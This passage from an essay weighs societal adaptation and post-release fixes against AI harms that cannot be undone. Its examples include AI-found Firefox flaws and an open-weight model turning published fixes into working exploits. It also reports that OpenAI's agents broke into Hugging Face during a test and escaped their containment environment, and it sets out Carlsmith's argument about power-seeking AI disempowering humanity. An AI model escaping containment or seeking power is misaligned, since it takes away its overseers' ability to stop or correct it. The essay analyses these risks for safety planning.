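Society can also reduce the harm a model does without changing the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. The paper recommends adaptation alongside controls on AI, partly because controls obstruct beneficial uses and become less practical as more developers build advanced systems. Adaptation can protect people from models that nobody can recall, including downloaded ones.

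The developers of the Firefox web browser, for example, used an early version of Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview to search it for security flaws before equally capable open models were available. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in that search. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. An attacker who later obtains a similar model can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed the update.

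AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. But adapting also takes time, because defenders have to detect flaws, repair them and get people to install the repairs. Attackers can use a published repair before users have installed it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in an update into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic has also found that AI makes the period between a fix's publication and its installation more dangerous.

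The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives two views of who benefits more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its head, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considered this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders. Mozilla can fix its code and send the update to a huge number of people, whereas a hospital may have old equipment and few staff to update it.

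Adaptation is most useful where defenders know what to protect and can act before or soon after an attack. Those conditions hold for much ordinary cybercrime and fraud, where banks can also reverse some payments and insurers can pay for losses. Adaptation can also reduce the damage from a new disease, but nothing can reverse the deaths that occur before a vaccine is ready.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

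Each of these replies assumes that people survive the mistake and can still act on what they learn. Carlsmith argues that trial and error becomes much less acceptable as the possible harm grows. Aircraft are safe today partly because engineers learned from many crashes, but a laboratory that stores an engineered virus capable of killing almost everyone can't learn to store it safely through repeated escapes.

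Each correction begins with a fault in a model that has already been released, so a large number of possible corrections is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose each fault has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm before anyone corrects it. Over 40 faults, the chance of at least one irreversible harm is about 33%. Correcting faults faster can reduce the 1% by shortening the time each fault is active, but only if the harm takes longer to occur than the correction takes to make.

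Loss of control over AI is the most extreme case. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out Carlsmith's argument, which includes the premise that some AI systems' power-seeking would grow until it permanently disempowered humanity. If that happened, nobody could order a recall, publish a patch or adapt. People disagree about how likely this is. For anyone who takes it seriously, the corrections that count are those made beforehand, through testing, narrower uses or a delayed release of the weights.

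A slow takeoff can still help by producing smaller failures of the same kind first. Carlsmith describes an "unintentional deployment", in which a power-seeking system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence that nobody meant to give it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test also escaped an environment meant to contain them, though nobody has shown that they planned to gain lasting power. OpenAI was able to stop them and investigate. Their escape gives developers a chance to improve containment while the agents are still weak enough to stop. How much this helps depends on whether developers do so before they train much stronger agents.
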